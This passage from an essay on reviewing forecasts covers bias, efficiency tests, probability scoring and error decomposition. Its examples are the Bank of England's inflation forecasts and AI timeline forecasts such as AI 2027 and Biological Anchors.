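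In a simple model, each quarter brings one independent surprise of typical size, and a forecast error is the sum of all the surprises between the forecast and the outcome. Because the forecast periods overlap, the average of 13 one-year errors is then only about as reliable as the average of 3.6 independent ones, and the average of five three-year errors is about as reliable as the average of 1.2. The Bank's tests use standard errors that allow for overlap, but five observations contain almost no information about how errors up to twelve quarters apart are related. The five errors can still give reviewers a reason to look for a fault, but reviewers can't use them to measure a lasting bias.

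An average error can also come from bad luck, if most of the large surprises in a period push the same way. Comparing the forecasts with those of a rival model helps here too. In 2022–25 the model that extrapolates inflation from its own past had average errors of +3.3, +3.9 and +4.0 points at one, two and three years ahead. The Bank's were +1.9, +3.9 and +3.8. We would expect this pattern if surprises caused most of the bias. But it does not rule out a fault in the Bank's method, because the simple model and the Bank may both have relied too much on the calm years before 2020.

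Forecasts can also appear biased because of which version of the official data they are compared with. Since August 2021, the Bank's forecasts of GDP growth for the current quarter have had an average error of zero against the first official figures and +0.9 points against the later ones, because statisticians revised the figures upward.

Some biases are deliberate. Coroneo points out that the best forecast for policymakers depends on which errors they most want to avoid. A forecaster who thinks underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it will sensibly err on the high side. AI companies might want their risk forecasts to err this way, but a reviewer can distinguish caution from error only if the company recorded its intention in advance.

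### Efficiency

A forecast is efficient if nobody could have predicted its error from information available when the forecaster made it. Reviewers can't list everything that was available, but they can be sure that the forecaster knew their own earlier forecasts. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed testing whether forecasters make good use of these. The tests start from the forecast revision,

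*R*(*t* | *v*) = *ŷ*(*t* | *v*) − *ŷ*(*t* | *v* − 1),

which is the change in the forecast for quarter *t* between one publication and the next. For inflation in the last quarter of 2022, the Bank's successive revisions were +2.4, +4.4, +2.9 and −2.2 points. If a forecaster absorbs each piece of news at once, the next revision depends only on later news, so earlier revisions can't predict it. Three increases in a row could mean that the Bank was absorbing the news too slowly, or that bad news kept arriving.

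To tell these apart, the Bank looks at many quarters. One test regresses the last revision for each quarter on the five before it:

*R*(*t* | *t*) = α + β₁*R*(*t* | *t* − 1) + … + β₅*R*(*t* | *t* − 5) + *u*t.

If the forecasts are efficient, all five β coefficients are zero. A related test regresses the eventual forecast error on the latest revision:

ε = α + β*R* + *u*.

A positive β means that outturns tend to land even further in the direction of the revision, so the forecaster reacted too little. A negative β means that the forecaster overreacted. The third test comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz and regresses outturns on forecasts:

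*y* = β₀ + β₁*ŷ* + *u*.

Here, forecasts are efficient only if β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1. If β₁ were 0.5, for example, the forecaster could have done better by making forecasts that varied half as much.

The Bank reports a *p*-value for each test, which is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the forecasts were efficient. Some of its results for 2015–25 are:

| Test | Inflation | GDP growth | Wage growth | Unemployment rate |
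|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier revisions predict the last one | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Revisions predict errors, one year ahead | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Rescaling would improve forecasts, two years ahead | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Bank ran eight of these tests on each quantity, across all horizons. Unemployment forecasts failed seven at the 5% level, wage forecasts three and inflation forecasts one. With 32 tests in all, one or two would fail by chance even if every forecast were efficient, so the single failure for inflation means little. Seven failures out of eight are much harder to dismiss, even though the tests overlap. The unemployment forecasts also had a persistent bias and did worse than simple extrapolation one year ahead, so the evidence of a fault is strongest for them.

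Simple models can fail the tests too. One test checks whether earlier revisions predict the last one, and its *F*-statistic measures the strength of the pattern. The statistic was 20.3 for the Bank's unemployment forecasts and 8.1 for a model that just repeats the last observed rate. That model revises its forecast only when the rate changes, so its failure shows that changes in unemployment tend to continue. The Bank's larger figure suggests that its staff also spread their response to news over several quarters.

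Passing a test is weak evidence of efficiency when there are few observations. For inflation one year ahead, the estimated β in the regression of errors on revisions was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.43. This is consistent with no underreaction, but also with the Bank making revisions half as large as they should have been.

Reviewers can also check whether forecasts of one quantity predict errors in another. The Bank found signs that it had underestimated how strongly wage growth feeds into inflation two to three years later. It treats these results as tentative because they depend heavily on the period chosen and compare only two quantities at a time.

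AI forecasters can test whether their revisions predict later revisions without waiting for the outcome, even for dates far in the future. Eli Lifland's median date for AGI moved earlier by twelve years, then earlier by another seven, and then later by two. Two large moves in the same direction are only a hint of slow adjustment. A forecaster who published a dated estimate each quarter of the probability of AGI by 2035 would have a testable series within a few years. A probability is better for this test than a median date, which can drift predictably as time passes even if the forecaster reacts correctly to news.

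### Scores for probability forecasts

A forecast that gives a 2.3% chance of an event has no error in the usual sense, but it can have a score. If *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened).

Lower is better for both. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The scores for that result, and for the one that didn't happen, are:

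| Forecast | Brier, gold | Log, gold | Brier, no gold | Log, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Both groups scored far worse than an uninformed forecast of 50% would have. The experts did modestly better than the superforecasters on the Brier score and more clearly better on the log score. Their log scores differed by 1.32 because the experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability.

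If the true probability of an event is *p*, the average Brier score of a forecaster who says *q* is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The first term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so only the differences between their scores show who is more accurate. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) makes this point about forecasting tournaments, and the same reasoning applies to relative RMSE. A Brier score of 0.2 may be excellent on hard questions but poor on easy ones.

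The formula also shows that one question can settle little. If the true probability in 2022 was below 5.45%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, the superforecasters' 2.3% was closer to it than the experts' 8.6%. The gold medal makes a higher probability more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the experts judged the odds better.

The choice of score matters most for rare events. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores worse than a forecast of 2%, but the Brier score rises only from 0.96 to 0.98, while the log score rises from 3.9 to 4.6. A forecast of 0% would receive an infinite log score. The log score's severity suits forecasts of catastrophe, where the difference between a chance of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 could change what a company does. But if the catastrophe doesn't happen, both forecasts get nearly perfect scores under either method, and a reviewer learns almost nothing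 about which was right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The two groups tried to persuade each other for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show which group to trust about the long run.

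The first large test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

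Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI reached on four measures (the Olympiad, the mathematics test MATH, the general knowledge test MMLU and the reading test QuALITY), and specialists gave 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. A general belief that technology moves slowly can't explain both errors, and a rule such as "expect faster progress next time" would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse.

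Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The institute explains that a prediction of no change was hard to beat on many of the questions because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On the AI tests, however, scores rose even more than the participants expected, so a forecast of no change would have done worse than theirs. AI forecasters need a benchmark forecast that is harder to beat, such as an extension of the recent trend. They should also report results for AI separately, because a combined average can hide a large miss among the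 questions on which nothing happened.

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the superforecasters' misses on AI nor their general record can settle whether they underestimate the risk of catastrophe. The test was weak, however, because it had only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and because someone can be good at predicting test scores without knowing what very capable AI would do. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

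### Grading a scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* makes many linked predictions in different units. Its authors combine them using a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that the world is moving at the scenario's speed and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. It reached that level by October, about six months after publication. Dividing two by six gives roughly a third of the predicted pace.

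In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was well behind. The scenario predicted that it would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.

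The overall figure depends on how the authors average. Averaging within categories and then across them gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors prefer to average by category because they are more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with computing power than about how much of it companies will have. That is a sensible reason, but the choice makes a large difference, since one year of the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% and about 14 months at 84%.

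The authors graded the scenario again later in 2026 and put the pace at roughly 70–90%. They had also changed what they were measuring, so the apparent acceleration may partly reflect that change. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because these were old, and a prediction about Chinese computing power for lack of data. They also graded the two uplift predictions against separate estimates of public and internal uplift, instead of a single estimate for both.

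Such changes can move the figure even when the pace of AI has not changed, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 15 predictions, as in the first grading. Seven are about computing power and are exactly on pace, two are about benchmarks and are at 20%, and the other six, two in each of three categories, are at 60%.

| Predictions counted | Average by item | Average by category |
|---|---|---|
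| All 15 | 73% | 60% |
| Without the two on benchmarks | 82% | 70% |
| Also without three of the seven on computing power | 76% | 70% |

Dropping the two slow predictions raises the average by category from 60% to 70%. Then dropping some of the computing predictions lowers the average by item but does not change the average by category. Reviewers have good reasons to drop old predictions, since a benchmark score from mid-2025 is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing a year later. But to tell whether progress has sped up, they have to recalculate the earlier figure using only the predictions that remain.

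The answer affects the authors' forecasts because they use the multiplier to adjust their dates. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

A pace below 100% is not necessarily a miss. When the group published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, a year later than in the scenario, so he already thought the world would probably move more slowly. The group devised the multiplier to grade the scenario and had not forecast it. Without a published probability distribution for it, a reviewer can't tell whether 65% was a miss.

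## Finding the cause of a miss

A reviewer can know the size, bias and efficiency of a set of forecasts and still not know why they went wrong. Error decomposition is the most direct way to find out. The reviewer reruns an old forecast, replacing one assumed input at a time with its true value, and sees how much of the error disappears. If *f* is the forecasting model, *a* the inputs it assumed, *x* their true values and *y* the outturn, then

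*y* − *f*(*a*) = [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*)] + [*y* − *f*(*x*)].

The term *f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*) is the effect of wrong inputs. The term *y* − *f*(*x*) is the error that would have remained if the forecaster had known every input in advance. This remaining error comes from faults in the model, mistaken judgements and any shocks the inputs do not describe.

### The August 2021 inflation forecast

In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and fall back towards 2% by the end of 2023. Instead, inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022. The Bank had predicted about 2.6% for that quarter, so the error was 8.2 percentage points, the largest for any quarter in that forecast.

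Energy prices were the obvious possible cause. The Bank had assumed a wholesale gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% below the actual price. Staff updated the old forecast in COMPASS with actual energy prices, which raised the forecast by about 4 points at the peak, counting both household energy bills and the indirect effects on supply chains and demand.

Staff then looked at the prices Britain's trading partners charge for their exports, excluding fuel. Shortages after the pandemic had pushed these up much faster than the Bank expected. Under the Bank's standard assumptions about pass-through, the share of a cost increase that reaches consumers, the actual export prices added almost 1 point. Using the detailed breakdown of consumer prices, especially those of goods, staff estimated that export prices had added about 2 points more than that.

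| Source of the error | Percentage points | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 | Rerun with the 2025 version of COMPASS |
| Export prices, standard pass-through | almost 1 | Rerun with the models of August 2021 |
| Export prices, extra pass-through | about 2 | Staff estimate from consumer prices |
| Remainder | about 1 | Subtraction |

The remainder is only approximate, because the other figures come from different methods. It also leaves out interest rates. Investors in August 2021 expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 points, but the Monetary Policy Committee raised it by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. Some of that tightening came early enough to hold down inflation in late 2022, so the forces pushing inflation up must together have added more than 8.2 points.

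The Bank counts all 3 points from export prices as the effect of "global factors", but they combine two kinds of error. If the Bank had known the future path of export prices, its 2021 models would have corrected only 1 point. The other 2 came from a wrong estimate of how strongly those prices affect British inflation. That estimate may have been reasonable, because export prices normally pass through to inflation slowly and incompletely. The Bank suggests that this happened unusually fast this time because the shock hit almost every company at once and came with shortages. A decomposition can show that a link in the model was wrong for this episode, but a reviewer still has to judge whether anyone could have known that beforehand.

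The share of the error assigned to each wrong assumption can also depend on which assumption the forecaster corrects first. Suppose a forecaster expects import prices to rise by 2% and a tenth of the rise to reach consumers, which adds 0.2 points to inflation. Import prices actually rise by 12% and a quarter of the rise reaches consumers, which adds 3.0 points, so the error is 2.8 points.

| Corrected first | Due to import prices | Due to pass-through |
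|---|---|---|
| Import prices | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Pass-through | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The arithmetic is correct in both rows. A reviewer who wants to defend the model could choose the second row, so it is better to set the order in advance or publish both.

The Bank's figure for energy has a related problem. Staff used the version of COMPASS with the improved treatment of energy, so some of the 4 points may be effects that the 2021 models would have missed even with the right prices. The Bank also ran its conditioning assumptions through the 2021 models, but as a group, so that result combines energy with interest rates, the exchange rate and government spending. Running the true energy prices alone through both the old and new models would show how much of the error came from wrong prices and how much from the old model's treatment of energy.

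### The errors that inputs do not explain

Energy prices cannot explain why inflation stayed high. For forecasts published since August 2021, inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher. The Bank of England reran these forecasts with the models that had produced them, replacing its assumptions about inputs such as energy prices with the actual values, and the errors hardly shrank. For forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, using the actual energy prices increased the error. Energy prices fell further than the Bank had assumed, which should have left inflation below the forecast, but it was above. Export prices, which the Bank had expected to fall for longer than they did, explain about half a point of the average error for forecasts made up to May 2023.

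In the same exercise for GDP, unlike for inflation, wrong assumptions about energy prices, interest rates and government borrowing explained most of the two-year errors. This makes the inflation result more informative, because it shows that the method can trace errors to a forecast's assumptions as well as to its model.

The Bank mainly attributes the persistent inflation errors to second-round effects, in which workers who have lost purchasing power win higher pay and their employers then raise prices. Staff estimated these effects by simulating inflation with and without the feedback from prices to wages, using a British version of a model by the economists Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard. The difference was nearly 1 percentage point in late 2023. The Bank also thinks wage bargaining or companies' pricing may have changed more permanently. Its core models are linear, so they cannot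 represent companies that start to behave differently once inflation is high.

A weakness of this kind of decomposition is that the reviewer uses the suspect model to work out what went wrong. Suppose higher energy prices raise wages a year later, but the model has no such link. A rerun with true energy prices will leave the wage effect in the unexplained remainder, and the reviewer will conclude that energy had little to do with the miss. Second-round effects are an example, since energy and import prices set them off. The Bank's result means that the inputs do not explain the later errors through the links in its models. That is a reason to suspect the models, but the original shocks may still have mattered.

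Reviewers can check a decomposition with a method that does not use the model. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, by two Bank economists (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024), regressed inflation errors since 2011 on errors in the assumed contribution of energy to inflation. Energy surprises accounted for 13% of the variation in errors for the current quarter, 71% two years ahead and 69% three years ahead. The two-year figure covers many forecasts made before August 2021 that missed the 2022 surge entirely, so it need not contradict the Bank's reruns. A regression also attributes to energy the effects of other shocks that happened at the same time. Two years ahead, each extra point of energy's direct contribution went with an inflation error of 2.15 points. The direct effect can explain only one of those points, so the rest must come from energy's indirect effects or from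 simultaneous shocks such as supply shortages.

### The Blanchard–Leigh test

Error decomposition requires a working copy of the old model, which outsiders rarely have. In 2013 Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh published a test that needs only the forecasts and the outturns. They applied it to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) forecasts for the eurozone after the global financial crisis, when many governments were cutting spending and raising taxes. For each country *i*, the regression is

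*e*ᵢ = α + β*F*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ,

where *e*ᵢ is the error in the growth forecast, *F*ᵢ is the size of the cuts and tax rises that the IMF had forecast, and *u*ᵢ is everything else. The IMF knew its own forecast of the cuts when it forecast growth. If it had judged their effect correctly, the size of the planned cuts would say nothing about the later error, and β would be zero.

A non-zero β measures how badly the forecaster misjudged the link. Suppose the IMF assumed that cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce output by 0.5%, but they actually reduce it by 1.5%. A country planning cuts of 1% of GDP will grow by 1 percentage point less than forecast, and a country planning cuts of 3% will fall short by 3 points, so β is −1. According to Kanngiesser and Willems, Blanchard and Leigh found that growth fell short of the forecasts where the IMF had expected the strongest cuts, and concluded that the IMF had underestimated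 the fiscal multiplier, the change in output caused by each euro of spending cuts or tax rises.

The test uses forecast cuts instead of actual ones because disappointing growth may itself lead a government to cut more. This works only if the forecasts predict what governments go on to do, as Blanchard and Leigh acknowledged. Using forecasts also doesn't rule out a third factor. The countries that planned the deepest cuts may have had the weakest banks or the most frightened lenders, in which case their growth might have disappointed under any budget.

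Another objection applies even if the non-zero estimate of β is right. Coroneo points out that structural change can make forecasts look inefficient afterwards although they were rational when made. If multipliers were unusually large after the financial crisis, a forecaster who relied on earlier decades made a reasonable mistake, and one who now adopts the larger multiplier permanently may overestimate multipliers in normal times.

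### Wages, unemployment and interest rates

Kanngiesser and Willems adapted the test to a single country by comparing forecasts made at different dates. For each variable *x*, such as wage growth, they estimated two equations:

inflation error *h* quarters ahead = α + β × (forecast of *x* two quarters ahead) + *u*

actual *x* = γ + δ × (forecast of *x* two quarters ahead) + *v*.

For the February 2019 forecast, for example, they matched predicted wage growth for the third quarter of 2019 with the error in the inflation forecast three years ahead, for the first quarter of 2022. They chose forecasts of *x* two quarters ahead because more distant ones are less likely to come true. They report β/δ, which adjusts for forecasts of *x* typically coming only partly true. They define errors as forecast minus outcome, so their signs are the opposite of those used here.

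The main sample runs from November 2011, when the Bank adopted COMPASS, to early 2024. In the results, "real" wage growth means wage growth minus inflation.

| When the Bank forecast higher… | …outturns differed from its forecasts in this way |
|---|---|
| Real wage growth | Inflation was higher two and three years ahead |
| Unemployment | Inflation was lower two and three years ahead |
| GDP growth | Inflation was higher up to two years ahead, then lower at three |
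| Interest rates | Inflation was lower at every horizon, and unemployment was lower three years ahead |

The wage result suggests that the Bank underestimated how much pay rises feed into prices. The unemployment result has at least two possible explanations. In the standard relationship called the Phillips curve,

inflation = expected inflation − κ(*u* − *u*\*),

where *u* is the unemployment rate, *u*\* is the rate at which unemployment puts no pressure on inflation and κ is the strength of the effect. The Bank may have set κ too low, or it may have set *u*\* too high. Either fault would make a forecaster underestimate how much a given level of unemployment holds inflation down, so the regression can identify the faulty link without identifying what is wrong with it.

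The paper uses the yield on three-year government bonds as its measure of interest rates, because the Bank's own rate was stuck near its minimum for much of the period. Higher rates reduced inflation more than the Bank expected, but did less damage than expected to jobs and, in the first year, to wages. The paper suggests that higher rates worked partly by lowering people's expectations of inflation, which would slow price rises with fewer job losses.

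When Kanngiesser and Willems extended the sample back to 1997, the evidence on wages disappeared and the result for unemployment reversed: the Bank now seemed to have overestimated unemployment's effect on inflation. The Bank may have overcorrected at some point, or the economy may have changed. Omitted variables could also distort the results. Controlling separately for energy prices and the exchange rate hardly changed them, but other variables might also move wages and prices together. The Bank of England adds that some of its rival statistical models have the same apparent faults, including one in the link from wages to inflation. A change in the economy explains this more easily than a mistake peculiar to the Bank's staff.

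The Committee's published forecasts may also differ from what its models implied. Its inflation forecasts two and three years ahead have usually been close to the 2% target, and Kanngiesser and Willems think members may have been reluctant to publish anything far from it. If so, the Committee might have forecast rapid wage growth but still published an inflation forecast close to 2%, even when the staff's models implied higher inflation. It would then look from the regression as if the Committee had misjudged the link between wage growth and inflation, when it had been cautious about what it published.

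The regressions and the reruns both point to wages and prices as the weak part of the Bank's forecasts. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent, because both rely on inflation data from 2021 to 2023. They are stronger grounds for doing more work on that part of the model than for adopting any particular new number in it.

### Whether the errors were a warning

The Bank of England emphasises unforeseeable shocks in its account of 2021 and 2022. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that such shocks explain some of the failure, but argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. Inflation kept exceeding the Bank's next-quarter forecasts by growing amounts, and they think the Bank could have used this pattern to improve its later forecasts.

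A related paper, *A Novel Approach to Forecasting after Large Forecast Errors*, describes the method. After a large error, the forecaster makes an intercept correction, which shifts the next forecast to start from the actual level of the data. The forecaster then tests whether the errors fit a lasting change in level or a broken trend, meaning a change in the rate of increase. Suppose inflation turns out 1, 2 and then 3 points higher than forecast, and the next forecast would be 4 points too low without a correction. Adding the latest error, 3 points, would still leave the forecast 1 point too low. Adding 4 points, because the errors have grown by one point each time, would leave no error. However, if inflation suddenly returns to the path in the original model, the forecast with the broken trend will be 4 points too high.

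Data published by Kanngiesser and Willems include several of the Bank's forecasts one quarter ahead:

| Forecast published | Quarter forecast | Forecast (%) | Outturn (%) | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Q2 2021 | 1.6 | 2.1 | +0.5 |
| May 2021 | Q3 2021 | 1.9 | 2.8 | +0.9 |
| February 2022 | Q2 2022 | 7.0 | 9.2 | +2.2 |
| August 2022 | Q4 2022 | 13.1 | 10.8 | −2.3 |

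The first three errors grow and share a sign, as Castle and her coauthors argue. But in August 2021 the Bank had seen only the half-point error, and could tell from its latest estimates that another of nearly a point was coming. No reasonable trend through those figures reaches 10.8% by the end of 2022. The method could not have prevented most of the 8.2-point error, and Castle and her coauthors do not claim that it foresees shocks. Castle says in INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* that "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift, our forecasts are very accurate."

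Their case is stronger for the forecasts that came next. In November 2021 and February 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bank's forecasts for the end of 2022 were still far too low. A forecaster who had treated the earlier errors as the start of a trend would probably have raised their forecast sooner. But the same forecaster might have gone wrong in August 2022, when the Bank's forecast was already too high and adjusting for the earlier errors would have raised it further.

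Decomposing the August 2021 forecast can show what it lacked but can't settle this disagreement, because slow reaction is visible only across successive forecasts. The Bank's efficiency tests cover successive forecasts, and for inflation they found only weak evidence that earlier revisions predicted later ones. Shocks therefore remain the best explanation for the size of the August 2021 error, though slow reaction may well have made the next few errors larger.

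Before adopting the method, a reviewer would want to know how often it raises false alarms in calm years, as well as how it performs in the episode that motivated it. Castle and her coauthors propose using it alongside the Bank's models. Rival models have weaknesses too. The Economics Observatory describes one that captured the 2022 surge well but predicted too much inflation for 2023. It assumed that 80% of the previous year's inflation would pass into labour costs, when the true figure was 60%, and that difference alone added about 2 points to the forecast.

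### The Biological Anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Biological Anchors*, then the most influential forecast of when AGI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly the computation available to AI developers was growing. Her forecast was the date when developers would have enough. Her central estimate was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040.

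AGI forecasts have an advantage for reviewers that is easy to overlook. Nobody has to wait until the 2050s to check the inputs, because those already have outturns. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's assumptions with later measurements by Epoch AI. The important quantity is effective compute, which Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines as

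effective compute = software × physical compute.

If better algorithms let developers train the same system with half as many calculations, effective compute doubles even without new chips. Cotra had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms would improve 1.3-fold, which implies about 2.8-fold growth in physical compute. According to Alexander, effective compute actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient.

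Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a reviewer can divide the gap between the factors in any order and get the same shares. The whole gap is ln(10.7/3.6), or 1.09. Algorithms contribute ln(3.0/1.3), or 0.84, which is 77% of the gap, and physical compute contributes the other 23%.

Alexander took his comparison from a report card by John Crox (2025), *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, but the original differs in ways that matter. Crox was updating a model that Davidson had published in 2023, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. He puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. The parameters in Crox's notes imply that Davidson had algorithms improving about 1.24-fold a year, so the shares are different:

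| Model and factor | Assumed yearly growth | Later estimate | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 77% |
| Cotra, physical compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 23% |
| Davidson, algorithms | 1.24-fold | 3.0-fold | 56% |
| Davidson, physical compute | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 44% |

Algorithms were the largest source of error in both models, but only in Cotra's did they dominate.

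To see how this affected the date, Crox reran Davidson's model, which had predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy by about 2040. He switched to Epoch AI's growth rates and cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
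| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built scenarios that allowed for slower growth as training became more expensive, and these gave an average date of 2030. Epoch AI's growth figures alone would have moved the model's date only to late 2034, although Alexander attributes the 2030 date entirely to them. The order of correction matters again here, because faster growth brings the date forward by five to six years if Crox changes it first, but by only three or four if he lowers the requirement first.

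The evidence is also stronger for the new growth rates than for the lower requirement. Crox's growth rates come from measurements, which replace an earlier assumption. His lower requirement is still a guess, derived from his own estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox admits that the true share might be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%, which would move the date substantially.

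Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress is open to dispute, because nobody observes it directly. In a comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one reader objected that the post's high estimate depended on including a few models whose makers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips fully occupied. Statistics count the result as growth in computation, although much of it comes from better software. A reviewer who drew the line between computation and software differently would attribute different shares of the same progress to each.

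### Why the sensitivity analysis missed it

Cotra based her estimate for algorithms mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition system, halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, whereas AGI might need progress on several problems at once. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the error in this parameter came from the paper's figure and 30% from Cotra's adjustment. Alexander reports later research in which measured progress was up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

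A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result most. Cotra discussed which parameters were important and gave readers a tool to try their own values. Even so, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. He cites the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who explains that the model used a single fixed value for each of several important variables, including algorithmic efficiency, instead of a probability distribution. The uncertainty in the final date therefore didn't include uncertainty about how fast algorithms would improve.

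A simplified version of the model shows how much that mattered. If growth is constant, the wait for AGI is

years = log₁₀(required compute / current compute) / log₁₀(yearly growth).

Suppose the required amount is a trillion times the current amount. The wait is 21.6 years if the amount grows 3.6-fold a year and 11.7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. At the slower rate, making the requirement ten times smaller shortens the wait by only 1.8 years. The requirement would have to be more than 300,000 times smaller to shorten the wait as much as the faster growth does. The debate about the report focused more on the requirement, including its comparisons to brains and evolution, than on the growth rate.

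Cotra had written that of the four main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". A reviewer in 2020 could have compared that admission with the formula and seen that the least researched input was also one of the most powerful. Alexander thinks a formal analysis using probability distributions might have revealed the same thing. The distributions would have had to be wide, however, because one running from Cotra's 1.3 to the 1.7 in her main source would still have excluded the 3.0 that Epoch AI later measured.

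The decomposition also assumes that Cotra would have kept all her other inputs if she had known the true rate for algorithms. Forecasters sometimes adjust a model until its answer looks reasonable, as *AI 2027* did with the curve in its graph. In 2020 a date around 2030 would have struck many readers as absurd, and a forecaster who got one might have raised the requirement. A reviewer can rule this out only if the forecaster kept the earlier versions of the model, with the date each one gave.

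## Who carries out the review

The people who know most about a forecast are usually the ones who are embarrassed when it fails. For example, only Ajeya Cotra can say whether she would have kept the other inputs to her forecast if she had known how fast algorithms would improve, but she has a stake in the answer. An organisation that wants a review therefore has to decide how much inside knowledge to give up for independence.

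Forecasters who review their own work have every file and understand the model, but they are not independent and easily overlook assumptions that none of them has doubted. A separate unit in the same organisation has almost the same access and did not make the forecasts, but its staff still work for the same employer and often share the forecasters' view of the subject.

An invited outsider brings different experience and a reputation that does not depend on the host. But the host decides what the review covers, so awkward questions may fall outside it, and the outsider soon leaves, so good advice may be neglected afterwards. Critics with no connection to the forecasters can ask whatever they like but usually have only the published record. For example, Coroneo could test the accuracy of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts using published data, but only the Bank's staff could rerun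 them with different inputs.

### The Bank of England's reviews

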